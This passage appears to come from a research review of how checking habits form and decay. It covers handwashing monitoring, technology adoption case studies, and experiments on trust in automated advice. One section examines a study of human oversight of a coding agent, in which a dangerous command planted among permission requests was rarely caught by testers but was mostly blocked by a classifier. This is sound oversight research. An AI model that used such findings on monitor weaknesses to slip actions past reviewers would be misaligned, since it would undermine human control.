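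RFID Journal mentions a rival explanation, that staff took the end of monitoring as a sign that management no longer cared. An organisation that plans to end supervised checking should keep the supervision light from the start if supervision displaces motivation. If staff are instead reacting to an apparent loss of interest, managers can remove the supervision as long as they keep asking about the checks. A trial could distinguish the two explanations by withdrawing badges from all units while managers in half of them kept discussing hygiene every week. Staats and colleagues did not study management policies, so they could not make this comparison, even roughly.

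Other hospital studies found that the effects of observation fade. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, compared electronic monitoring with human auditors and found that the auditors affected hand hygiene only for a limited time. *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene?* (Becker's ASC Review) describes a rehabilitation unit in Toronto that ran a monitoring system three times, at six-month intervals. Dispenser use rose with monitoring, fell as the monitoring continued, and stopped falling when a new period began.

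An experiment in rural India had the opposite result. *Rational Habit Formation* reports that monitoring and incentives raised handwashing in households with sensor-equipped soap dispensers, and that the effects lasted well after both had ended. This is closer than the hospital data to a test of whether habits carry over, and it is good evidence that an initial period of supervision can have lasting effects.

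We can only guess why the results differ. A family washes its hands a few times a day, at home and for its own benefit, while a nurse may have up to 100 occasions to do so in a shift, under an employer's rule and for the benefit of patients. Most office workers who check AI drafts are probably more like the nurse, since their employer sets the rule and much of the harm from a missed error falls on other people.

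### Pandemic habits

The pandemic made hundreds of millions of people adopt new safety routines at once. *Habit formation of preventive behaviours during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zhang, Adriaanse and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 800 Dutch adults weekly for 20 weeks, from July to November 2020. It asked about keeping 1.5 metres apart in three situations and washing hands in three others. On average, respondents reported complying on 71% to 91% of occasions, depending on the situation.

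Keeping distance felt more automatic by the end of the study. Ratings rose most for distancing from guests at home, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings for handwashing before meals and after coming home rose less than half as much, and those for handwashing after using the toilet, which were already above 6, did not rise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people's intentions still predicted what they did. In supermarkets, intentions predicted distancing less and less, and by the last phase hardly at all, as would be expected if distancing had become a habit. But by then the government was enforcing distancing more strictly, and supermarkets had markings on the floor. Shoppers might have kept their distance without any particular intention, just by following the markings. Handwashing remained closely tied to intention throughout, even though people did it many times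 a week.

The study can't show whether distancing or handwashing habits outlived the advice, because that advice stayed in force for all 20 weeks. Policy changed sharply during the autumn, but mostly towards more restriction. Zhang and colleagues expect that distancing habits could break down if the physical cues disappeared.

The data also illustrate Heckman's warning about differences between people. At least 70% of the variation in compliance was between respondents rather than within respondents over time. Someone who was careful in July was very likely to be careful in November, but that may only mean she was a careful person.

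### Habits of acting and habits of skipping

Nearly all of this research concerns habits of doing something. Singh and colleagues excluded studies of people trying to stop a behaviour, so their figure of two to five months applies to adding a behaviour to one's routine. Failing to check is harder to classify because it may not be a habit at all.

For about three quarters of the hospital workers in Buyalskaya's analysis, the model predicted less hand washing on the way into a room than on the way out. A nurse who always washes when leaving and never when entering is perfectly predictable, so the method would count her as having a habit even though she misses half of her washes. The badge data can't show whether she has learned to walk straight to the patient or has never learned to stop at the dispenser and each time has something more urgent to do.

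If a skimmer in the policy team has never formed a habit of opening sources, she will probably open them when she has a free hour and knows the note matters. If she has learned to click "accept" whenever a draft appears, much as some doctors dismiss medical alerts by reflex, she will sometimes accept a draft she had meant to read. Time and a prompt would probably not get her to check in this case, though they probably would if she had only never formed the habit of checking.

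A habit of clicking "accept" should form faster than a habit of checking, since clicking takes a single movement and may happen many times a day. Checking takes more steps and more time, which makes it more like going to the gym. The exact times are only a rough guide, but a rule requiring everyone to check for eight weeks could easily end before checking becomes a habit, while eight weeks of unsupervised use could be enough for clicking "accept" to become one.

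### What carries over to checking AI output

The doorway is a fixed cue for handwashing, and the response is nearly the same each time. Checking a draft requires deciding what to test and judging the result. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, people rated handwashing the second simplest of 25 behaviours, after sitting. A stable setting was more closely associated with automatic handwashing among people who found it complex. If the same is true of checking, frequent changes to an AI tool would probably hinder checking habits more than skimming habits.

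Opening sources could still become habitual even if judging them does not. Buyalskaya and colleagues describe the habit researcher Gardner's similar distinction between starting an act by habit and carrying it out by habit. Someone may set off to work by bicycle every morning without deciding to, and still ride with full attention. Monitoring mostly captures whether an act was started. The badges recorded that a dispenser had released soap or sanitiser, not that hands were clean, and a log of opened sources would similarly not show how well people read them.

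Nurses and AI users can also have different reasons for doing fewer safety checks. Patients don't become safer to touch as a nurse gains experience, so a nurse whose compliance slips after month 20 is unlikely to be responding sensibly to a lower risk. AI tools do improve, so a policy team that checks less after a supervised first year may have good reason to. To find out, the team would need to know how many errors remain in the drafts nobody checked.

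## Case studies of organisations adopting new technology

The hospital badges recorded how often staff washed their hands, but not how a ward came to treat a certain level of handwashing as normal. Case studies supply this kind of detail. A researcher who spends months with a department can see the order of events and often the reasons for them, for instance that a team dropped its second reader the week after a colleague left.

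Case studies can't show how common a pattern is, because most cover only a few organisations. They also can't easily show that a habit lasted because it formed early. The manager, staff and deadlines that shaped the first weeks are usually still there a year later, and could still be producing the same practice. Most of the well-known cases also predate generative AI and concern working practice in general, so they apply to checking AI output only by analogy.

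### The window after a technology arrives

Tyre and Orlikowski (1992), in *Windows of opportunity*, studied when organisations modify a new technology and the way they work with it. Their 1994 version, *Windows of Opportunity*, uses evidence from three manufacturing and service organisations. Tyre and Orlikowski found that adaptation was highly discontinuous, not gradual as earlier researchers had often assumed. Users explored and changed the technology for a brief period after its introduction. Routine then set in, and problems still unsolved by then often became part of normal practice. Later changes came in episodes, after an unexpected event or after users discovered something new.

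*Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, says that effort and attention fall dramatically "after the first few months of use". By then, people are focused on their regular work and take for granted both the technology and their own assumptions about it.

In a hypothetical case, a policy team's AI tool links each claim to its source, but the documents take 30 seconds to open. In the first month, someone might complain and get the IT department to fix the delay. If nobody does, the team will probably have stopped noticing it by month six, and a new member will learn that people on the team don't open sources.

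Adaptation may drop because users have run out of problems to fix, so a drop doesn't prove that a window has closed. Suppose a new system has 40 faults and its users fix 40% of the remaining ones each month. They fix 16 in the first month and about 31 in the first three, and after a year fewer than one remains. Most of the fixes come early even though no window has closed. If users instead stop fixing faults after month three, about nine remain a year later.

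The two accounts therefore differ in whether problems remain once the activity stops. *Windows of Opportunity* reports that they often did. MIT Sloan Management Review adds that users often returned to unresolved problems later, which suggests that they could have solved at least some of them earlier. This is the best reason to think the study shows something like lock-in, and not just people sensibly leaving alone a technology that now worked.

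That finding is only indirect evidence about checking rates, because a team could settle on a method of checking in month two and then apply the same method to fewer and fewer drafts. The window also implies that the practice most likely to last is the one in place when the window closes, which may differ from the practice in week one. People look closely at a new tool partly because it is new, and this may explain why the policy team read line by line in the first week. If so, what the team does in month three is a better guide for a manager who wants to know what will last.

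Some problems will appear only after the initial period of adjustment to a new technology. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) discusses factory machines that worked very well in the development laboratory and then failed in the plant. An AI tool might similarly do well in a pilot on familiar topics, then fail months later when the team first uses it on an unusual one. By then, staff may be less inclined to change how they work.

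A surprising failure could lead a team to reconsider whether to check AI output, but a team in a learning trap will probably need outsiders to notice the failure, such as a minister's office that complains about an invented statistic. Even without a failure, the team may start checking again if a colleague discovers that asking the tool for page numbers halves the time a check takes.

### Whether effort at the start pays off

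A larger sample gives some support to the idea that early effort matters. *Effectiveness of Organizational Responses to Technological Change in the Production Process* covers 48 introductions of new processes at eight plants owned by one maker of precision metal components. It examines three kinds of problem solving: modifying the technology before installation, working with outside technical experts during start-up, and having engineering and manufacturing staff work together on start-up. Introductions with intensive problem solving had shorter disruptions and larger gains.

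This is better evidence than a single case, although managers may have put more effort into projects they expected to succeed. The study also measured how well the introduction went, so it doesn't show whether anything staff learned to do during start-up lasted beyond it.

*Incorporators, Early Investors, and Learners* supports the opposite view. It followed organisations as they adopted an evidence-based practice, which is a way of working supported by research rather than a new machine. It identified three patterns of adaptation, all of which led to sustained use, and concluded that no single approach or particular amount of adaptation was necessary. An organisation that starts slowly may therefore still end up with a lasting practice. However, because all three approaches worked, the study provides little evidence about what would have made one fail.

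Managers may also be able to reopen a window deliberately, which matters for staged rollouts. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that several leading Japanese companies alternated between bursts of change and routine use, as European and American ones did, but that their managers actively exploited this pattern. If managers can do the same with checking habits, a poor first month is less serious than the window idea, taken strictly, implies.

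### Two hospitals with the same scanner

Another kind of case study compares organisations that adopt the same technology. Barley (1986), in *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*, observed two hospitals as they began to use the same type of CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Technologists operate the scanner and radiologists interpret the images.

At the hospital Barley called Suburban, the technologists were experienced, and most of the radiologists they worked with knew less about the scanner than they did. Technologists sometimes explained things to the doctors who were supposed to direct them, which both sides found uncomfortable. The radiologists increasingly kept away and left daily decisions to the technologists. At the other hospital, Urban, the radiologists were the ones who understood the scanner. They gave orders, overruled the technologists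 and sometimes took over the controls. Technologists gained some independence at both hospitals, but those at Suburban ended up with much more.

The scanner alone can't explain this difference. *Technologies-in-Practice* argues more generally that people partly create what a technology is in practice by how they use it. An organisation therefore can't predict how its staff will check an AI tool just from how another organisation's staff check the same one.

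Barley's comparison is weaker evidence that the early period caused what came later. Differences in knowledge of the scanner shaped the first weeks but also continued to matter afterwards, so the comparison doesn't test whether early habits lasted on their own. The growing independence of Urban's technologists looks more like the radiologists adjusting to the technologists' skill, since they had less reason to supervise people who had learned the job.

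Suburban suggests one way supervision of AI output could fade. Suppose a senior official in the policy team knows less about the tool than the junior who uses it every day. She may avoid asking how a draft was produced because the question would reveal this. Her reluctance would have nothing to do with how reliable the drafts are or how many good ones she has seen, and it might end if someone taught her to use the tool.

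### How surgeons led the first operations

*Disrupted Routines* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2001) studied 16 hospitals learning a less invasive form of heart surgery. Surgeons operated through a small incision instead of splitting the breastbone. They could see and feel less of the heart, so they depended more on what the rest of the team told them. All the hospitals had strong cardiac surgery departments, but some adopted the procedure far more successfully than others.

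The researchers traced much of the difference to how surgeons led the preparation and the first cases. At the more successful hospitals, surgeons chose team members carefully, explained why the procedure needed each of them, and held practice sessions. They used the early operations to get people to speak up when something seemed wrong, and the teams discussed afterwards what to change. Surgeons at the less successful hospitals were more likely to treat the procedure as a technical skill for them to master, with little change for anyone else.

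Checking an AI draft is similar to speaking up in an operating theatre, in that someone has to interrupt work that seems to be going well, usually over a worry that turns out to be unfounded. A manager who puts the tool's first draft on a screen and asks the team to find its mistakes sends a very different message about checking from one who scrolls through it and says it looks fine.

The study gives a believable account of how such messages could shape a team, and 16 hospitals make a coincidence less likely than two would. But the surgeon who encouraged people to speak up in the first operation was generally still in charge of later ones, so the later behaviour may have depended on continued encouragement rather than on habits formed in the first cases. To tell which, researchers would need to see what happened when a different surgeon took over an established team. Another limitation is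 that the study measured how successfully hospitals adopted the procedure, and a hospital can use a tool often without checking it well.

### Bankers and their analytical tools

Investment banking is a closer parallel, because bankers' tools produce analysis that people could question. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) examined how junior and senior bankers worked with analytical technologies whose inner workings they could not easily see. How juniors and seniors shared the work was linked to whether they questioned the tools or treated them as black boxes.

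A division of labour could prevent checking. If a junior runs the tool and a senior sees only the finished result, the junior may assume that the senior would spot anything odd, while the senior may assume that the junior has tested the tool. This could happen even if both are conscientious. Adding a second reviewer might make it worse by giving both another person to rely on.

Such an arrangement could also last a long time, since juniors who never learned to question a tool eventually become the seniors who review its results. A bank that looked only at individual habits would miss this, because retraining one junior would not change what the senior sees. But if the division of labour causes the lack of questioning, changing who does what should change the checking, however long the bank has worked the old way. The early period would then matter only to the extent that it fixed the division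 of labour.

### A department that kept changing

The main counterexample to the window idea comes from one of the two researchers behind it. In *Evolving with Notes*, Orlikowski (1995) describes the customer support department of a software company that she calls Zeta. In 1992, the department introduced a system for tracking customers' calls. It was built on Lotus Notes, a program that let colleagues share databases and messages. Two years later, Orlikowski interviewed 37 people, sat with support specialists while they took calls, and examined the system's records.

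One of the planned changes resembled a checking rule. Under the old system, specialists often recorded a call only after they had closed it, and in little detail. The new system required them to log every step, however small, towards solving a problem.

Other unplanned changes followed. Specialists began to offer colleagues help through the system unprompted, and developed norms for doing so. New roles appeared as the department redistributed its work. Managers had meant to use the records to monitor performance, but had not expected specialists to become competitive or to fear electronic surveillance. Later, the department connected the system to overseas support offices and to product development, where some developers resisted. Staff also later found that old records were useful for training.

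Orlikowski and Hofman, in *An Improvisational Model for Change Management*, sort such changes into three types. Anticipated changes happen as planned, emergent ones arise during the work, and managers introduce opportunity-based ones in response to something that has come up. According to AcaWiki's summary of Orlikowski's 1996 paper on this research, *Improvising Organizational Transformation Over Time*, she identified five phases of change over the two years, and people had not foreseen much of what was new in each. The paper itself describes the changes as subtle but significant, and attributes them to people adjusting their routines while they worked.

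This is hard to reconcile with the idea that practices become fixed after a few months, but there are several possible explanations. One is that disruptions make practices open to change again. Zeta's support department grew from 10 specialists in 1990 to 50 by the time of the study, while the company added products and the volume of calls rose, so its practices might hardly ever have become fixed.

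The two studies may also have recorded changes of different sizes. A team might rebuild its software twice in two years but make a small change to its working habits every week. A researcher who counted rebuilds would find long periods without change, while one who asked staff about their daily work would find constant change.

The type of technology probably matters as well. Orlikowski stresses that groupware such as Notes is open-ended, so people keep finding new uses for it. The National Academies' *People and Technology in the Workplace* (1991) likewise links successful use of flexible interactive tools to continued change in both the tasks and the tools, and treats unchanging routines as more often a sign of failure. Failure could also be the cause of unchanging routines, since people who have given up on a tool have no reason to adapt it. Still, generative AI seems much closer to groupware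 than to factory equipment, and suppliers update it often, which is a reason to expect the policy team's practice to keep changing after its first few months.

However, the original practice at Zeta persisted through constant change. Specialists were still logging their steps two years later, and most of the later changes used those records. At least 40 of the 50 specialists had joined since 1990, some of them presumably after the system arrived, so the practice probably spread to people who had no part in introducing it.

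The requirement to log never ended, so the specialists' continued logging isn't evidence of lock-in. Managers could also see the records, and the specialists had their own reasons to keep them. One told Orlikowski that detailed notes helped when returning to an unfinished problem. On the hospital wards, by contrast, handwashing gave nurses no such benefit and fell sharply when monitoring stopped. A checking practice might last longer if it leaves the checker with something useful later, such as a list of confirmed sources to reuse in the next note on the same topic.

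Orlikowski lists censorship among the unexpected results of logging at Zeta, presumably because specialists knew that others could read what they wrote. Staff who must log their checks of AI drafts might likewise leave out their doubts about a source.

Zeta was a favourable site because Orlikowski chose it to follow up an introduction of new technology that had already succeeded. Much of her account of how the changes unfolded relies on what people remembered two years later. According to AcaWiki, she regards the changes themselves as specific to Zeta and thinks only the process of continual adjustment is likely to apply more widely.

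### Workplaces with generative AI

There seems to be no comparable study yet of how a workplace established its routine for reviewing generative AI output. Researchers have begun to follow teams over time, but to measure other outcomes. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) compares software teams in industries including oil and gas and logistics, and focuses on efficiency, productivity and satisfaction. The researchers compared team members' reports with indicators such as the amount of work completed and the number of security vulnerabilities. Fewer vulnerabilities could result from better review or from a better tool.

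*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) studies small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. It treats three decisions as central to working with generative AI: when an output is good enough to reuse, when to escalate a problem, and when to switch to another tool or source. A checking practice would form through these decisions. In a very small business, one person may make all of them, so a lasting practice could be that person's own habit.

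A small study could follow such decisions from the first week. A researcher could sit with two or three teams every month for a year and note which outputs they open, which known problems they have stopped trying to fix, and what happened just before any change in their practice. The list of unfixed problems would be especially useful because it would help show whether a team had stopped raising problems because the tool now worked or because people had got used to its faults.

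## Laboratory experiments on early experience and later checking

Nobody can know how Suburban's radiologists would have behaved after a different first month with the scanner. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign participants' early experience with a system, but the sessions are usually short and participants lose little if they miss a mistake. Many researchers also measure how much people trust or follow the system's advice, which is only loosely related to how much of it they check.

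### A norm that outlived its founders

One of the closest approximations to a carry-over test is a 1961 experiment by Jacobs and Campbell. It used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in complete darkness seems to drift by a few centimetres. People who hear others exaggerate the movement tend to exaggerate it too, and the experiment tested whether the exaggeration would survive after the people who introduced it had left. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) describe the procedure in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*. Each group at first included confederates, who secretly worked for the experimenter and gave inflated estimates. After each round, one member left and a newcomer joined, until no confederates remained. Each replacement counts as one generation.

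The inflated estimates outlasted the confederates by about four or five generations. After that, the groups gave much the same estimates as control groups that had never included a confederate. The way a group started therefore affected people who had never met its founders, but this lock-in was temporary.

How long such an effect lasts depends heavily on how faithfully newcomers copy. In a simplified chain, each person learns only from the one before. If everyone takes 60% of the exaggeration from their predecessor and otherwise relies on what they see, 8% of it is left after five people. If they take 90%, 59% is left. Zucker (1977) repeated the experiment with instructions that emphasised membership of an organisation, and Mesoudi and Whiten report that the groups then passed on the norm significantly more faithfully. Offices may therefore preserve early practice better than groups of strangers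 in a dark room do.

Reading a draft closely takes longer than skimming it, whereas reporting a large movement takes no more effort than reporting a small one. A norm of close reading would therefore probably fade faster than the exaggerated estimates did, and a norm of skimming more slowly. Mesoudi and Whiten also describe an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which groups with changing members chose between anagrams with small, immediate payoffs and anagrams with larger, delayed ones. The groups gradually settled on the more profitable choice, and existing members steered newcomers towards it by telling them about the payoffs, not always truthfully. A policy team could find the right amount of checking in this way only if it learned the consequences of the errors it missed.

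Advice may influence newcomers more than seeing what others did. Schotter and Sopher had successive pairs play a game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Pairs developed conventions that lasted for long periods when they received advice from the previous pair, but not when they could see only what earlier pairs had chosen and earned. By analogy, the practice of opening the sources may last better if a colleague explains the reasons for it than if newcomers only see a log of colleagues doing it.

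Two other classic experiments show how such patterns form and how they can be misapplied. Bettenhausen and Murnighan (1985), in *The Emergence of Norms in Competitive Decision-Making Groups*, observed new groups as they bargained. They argued that members first act on what they know from similar situations, and that their shared experience then shapes what they expect of each other. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, had pairs play a card game until they developed joint sequences of moves. The pairs became faster and more reliable, but sometimes used a familiar sequence where another would have worked better. This is a clear example of a routine persisting after it has stopped being useful, though only within an experiment, not over a year.

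### Seeing the errors first or last

Researchers can also vary early experience by changing the order of events. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) asked people to review 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name that an image classifier had supposedly given it. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Participants saw either all the correct names first or all the wrong ones first. The 111 people in the analysis were novices or had taken at least a year of university entomology courses. They rated their trust in the system after every five photographs, and the study took about 20 minutes.

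The order made no significant difference to the novices' trust. They trusted the system too much either way, presumably because they couldn't tell which names were wrong. The order had a large effect on the experienced participants' trust. Those who began with correct names trusted the system more on average, and their trust fell as errors appeared. Those who began with errors started with low trust, which rose only slightly during the long run of correct names. One of them noticed that the system's accuracy "got much better towards the end", but by then distrusted it.

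At the end, participants estimated how often the system had been right. The experienced participants rated it as more accurate when the errors came last. An accurate count would have given 47.5% in either order, and relying mainly on recent memory would have given a lower figure when the errors came last. Updating does not easily explain the experienced participants' ratings. A learning trap does not easily explain them either, because everyone saw every photograph.

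The study still does not test whether early habits carry over to later work. One group's system got worse while the other's got better, so the two groups never worked under the same conditions. To test carry-over, Nourani and colleagues would have needed to give everyone a second set of photographs with the same mix of errors. They also asked every participant to judge every name, so people who distrusted the system could not check more of its output than people who trusted it.

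The novices may be the more instructive group for anyone who plans to introduce a tool by showing its failures. They encountered 21 errors in 40 photographs and still overestimated the system. New users who can't recognise a failure will learn little from seeing one unless someone explains what went wrong.

### Repairing a bad start

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed people for longer. Their 201 participants completed three sessions, spaced two days apart. In each session, they twice had to find the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They could ask an automated adviser to suggest a house, and could look at that house's details before submitting it. Each correct answer earned a 25p bonus. The adviser was either always right or always wrong within a session, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant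 to one of the eight possible sequences across the three sessions.

Trust could recover from a bad start. Among people whose adviser was wrong in the first session and right afterwards, trust rose in the second session and again in the third. When the adviser was right in two of the three sessions, their order did not significantly affect average trust. When it was right in only one, average trust was higher if that session came first than if it came last.

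The figures on behaviour come close to a carry-over test, because people with different first sessions later received equally good advice. The table below shows the share of requested suggestions that people submitted in the third session, calculated from the ratios that Tolmeijer and colleagues report for each task.

| Advice in sessions 1 and 2 | Submitted in session 3, if advice was right | Submitted in session 3, if advice was wrong |
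|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 86% | 11% |
| Wrong, then right | 63% | 6% |
| Right, then wrong | 82% | 14% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 70% | 13% |

The first session seems to have had a lasting effect on the results in the middle column. People whose adviser was wrong in the first session and right in the second submitted 63% of its correct suggestions, compared with 82% among people who had the opposite order. If people had given most weight to recent evidence, the second group should have submitted a smaller share, because its bad session came last. But the two percentages are based on only 35 and 28 suggestions, often two from the same person, and the difference could be due to chance.

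The last column comes closer to measuring checking, because people who submitted a wrong house had either not compared it with the requirements or had compared it badly. After two good sessions, people submitted 11% of the wrong suggestions, about the same as after two bad ones. So good early experience did not make them noticeably careless, at least over four days. But checking was easy, since one click displayed a house's details and participants had only three or five requirements to compare them with. They had also received at most four good suggestions by then, fewer than a member of the policy team gets in a week.

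### How much people learn from errors

If people check a tool according to how reliable they think it is, their checking depends on how much they learn from each of its mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The auction rules gave them a reason to bid exactly what they thought that chance was worth.

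Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A person indifferent to risk who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have valued the chance at $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. People responded in the right direction, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while this value fell by 20. They had to write the requests themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of the difference.

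Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the average bids, $0.23 and $0.25, were not statistically significantly different. If office workers also focus more on the number of failures than on their type, they will find it hard to check selectively. When a tool fails on unfamiliar topics, the right response is to read those drafts more closely, not to use the tool slightly less for everything. The bids came soon after the demonstration, and participants saw the results of their own requests only at the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through an afternoon of ordinary use.

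*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* gave participants an assistant that worked well at first for answering questions about videos, then made it give false answers in round three without telling them. Over the three rounds, about 15% more participants answered from the assistant alone for short videos and 17% more for long ones. In round three, people who had not watched the relevant segment got only about 20% of the questions right, yet average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5. Fact-checking rose slightly, although nobody told participants which answers were wrong.

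The experiment cannot show whether the two helpful rounds caused the failures in the third, because everyone who used the misleading assistant had the same helpful start. The researchers would have needed a comparison group whose assistant misled them from round one. That group might have accepted false answers just as readily, as people without feedback did when an assistant was wrong from the start.

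*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people did get feedback. Each of the 240 participants completed ten trials on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on questions about images, for a total of 7,200 trials. In each trial, they saw an AI answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the rating was exactly the same as before the feedback.

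This looks like evidence that people make up their minds early and stop learning, but small changes of mind may not show up on such a scale. The benchmark that Biswas and colleagues use treats a person's initial belief p as if it rested on S earlier trials. After c successes and f failures, the belief should be:

(S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

With p = 70% and S = 10, one success should raise the belief to 72.7%, and one failure should lower it to 63.6%. If the belief is still 70% after nine trials, the next success should add only 1.5 points. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten would leave the rating at 70 after either success, even if they were learning exactly as the formula predicts. Bored participants may also have changed their minds without moving the slider.

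As in the learning-trap example, early evidence changes a belief most, even without lock-in. Ratings changed somewhat more often in the first three trials of a task (36% to 37%) than in later ones (about 29% to 33%). Under the formula, however, the order of successes and failures does not affect the final belief. The entomologists' final estimates did depend on the order, so they are better evidence for a lasting first impression.

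Some of the unchanged ratings probably reflected inertia. People whose ratings never moved in 30 trials received feedback that differed from their expectations as much as everyone else's did. By the end of a task, their ratings were about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for people whose ratings had moved at least once. Rounding alone should not leave errors that large. Still, some people may have kept learning but stopped reporting their beliefs honestly, and the data can't distinguish them from people who stopped learning.

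When participants changed their ratings, the changes were close to the benchmark. The slope was 0.95 for those trials and 0.49 for all the trials analysed, where 1 would mean that people adjusted as much as the formula prescribes. The higher figure overstates how well participants adjusted, because it leaves out every trial in which they should have changed their rating and didn't.

### Visible failures and silent defects

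The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, with 36 programmers, comes closer to measuring actual checking than ratings and bids do. In each round of three tasks, the agent's code was correct in one, silently defective in another, and visibly broken in the third, with a failed test and a comment that pointed out the problem. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, usually while feeling confident.

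The order of the tasks gives some idea of how long participants stay alert after a visible failure. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Someone who was updating their estimate of the AI's reliability would hardly regain that much trust from a single good result. The drop looks more like a burst of alertness wearing off, which would be a very fast form of decay.

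The result is fragile, though, because all 11 cases came from six people. Those six found at most one silent defect in the second round, while participants as a whole found about half. They may have been worse at the task, and skill made a large difference: self-described beginners caught 17% of defects and advanced programmers caught 57%. Across all orders, participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before a round's visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive.

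Participants did better in the second round, after they had seen their results. This suggests that a full account of past mistakes may keep people alert for longer than one failed test does, although practice could also explain the improvement. Participants' experience with AI agents outside the laboratory was not associated with how many defects they caught. That is mild evidence against the idea that people bring strong checking habits with them, but 36 participants are too few to rule it out.

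### A dangerous command among routine requests

The largest of these experiments concerns Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for the user's permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

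Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. On the face of it, this difference is the strongest evidence from any experiment with an AI tool that checking decays.

However, decay can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved the dangerous command about 83% of the time even early in a session. They may have brought a habit of approving from their own work, since Claude Code users accept nearly all requests to approve a command in practice. They may also have thought they had nothing to protect, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. A developer whose own database was at stake would presumably look more closely, but it is hard to guess how much.

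Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people at different points, not from tracking anyone's vigilance over time. The comparison would be fair if Anthropic had drawn the command's position at random for each tester and kept everyone working until they reached it. Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement how it chose the position.

If the dangerous command always appears halfway through a session, the catch rate can appear to fall as people see more requests, even though nobody has become less careful. In an invented example, careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands and work slowly, seeing 30 requests in a session, while hasty testers refuse 5% and see 120. The careful testers meet the dangerous command at request 15 and the hasty ones at request 60, so the catch rate appears to fall from 25% to 5%. Placing the command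 at random wouldn't fully solve this if sessions varied in length, because only people with long sessions could meet it late.

Even a real decline in checking could come from updated beliefs rather than fatigue. After 50 harmless requests, a tester could reasonably think the next one is probably harmless too. A person who started with the belief in the learning-trap example would lower their expected error rate from 5% to 1.4%. Anthropic could distinguish updating from fatigue by telling some testers about the command they had missed and planting another one later. Testers who had been updating should become more careful, while tired ones might not.

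Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study when it made auto mode the default. In auto mode, an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so a low human catch rate makes auto mode look better. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to want an independent repetition, on code that the testers care about, before treating 13.6% as typical of developers, though it is not a good reason to doubt that 143 of 1,053 testers refused the command.

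### How long the effects lasted

The table sets out the span over which each experiment could have detected a lasting effect, and the explanation that its results fit best.

| Experiment | Span | Main measure | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Campbell | Four or five replacements of members | Estimates of movement | Lock-in that fades |
| Nourani and colleagues | About 20 minutes | Trust | Lock-in of early distrust, among experienced people only |
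| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Four days | Trust and use of advice | Updating, with a possible trace of the first session |
| Anthis and colleagues | One session | Bids to use the tool | Weak updating |
| *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* | About 20 minutes | Use of the assistant and the videos | Growing reliance, with updating by a minority |
| Biswas and colleagues | 30 trials | Stated beliefs | Updating, and probably some inertia |
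| Dissanayake and colleagues | One or two tasks | Catch rate | Fast decay of alertness, on thin evidence |
| Anthropic | 50 or more requests | Catch rate | Decay or updating |

The clearest signs of lock-in come from estimates and trust ratings. The two experiments that measured catch rates point to decay or updating instead. However, neither gave people different early conditions followed by identical ones, so they could hardly have found lock-in, and their results don't count against it.

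None of the experiments with automated advice lasted longer than four days, but the volunteers who formed health habits typically took about 66 days. A laboratory session can reveal a first impression or a lapse of attention, but it is too short for most habits to form. Researchers could adapt the housing task fairly cheaply to test for a habit. They could require half of the participants to open a house's details before submitting it, drop the requirement after a month, and count how often both groups opened the details over the following two months.

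## Observation of drivers and doctors after a new system arrives

Cars and hospital record systems can log what people do for much longer than a laboratory session. Researchers have used such logs to follow drivers through their first month with a car that partly steers itself, and doctors through the first months or years of a new on-screen alert. These people were doing real work, and the drivers' own safety was at stake. But most of the studies only follow people after a system arrives, so they can show that attention fell but seldom why, or whether a different start would have led to a different result.

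### Drivers in their first month with partial automation

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. The driver must still watch the road at all times and be ready to take over, because the system has trouble with many common road features. Adaptive cruise control manages speed and distance, but the driver steers.

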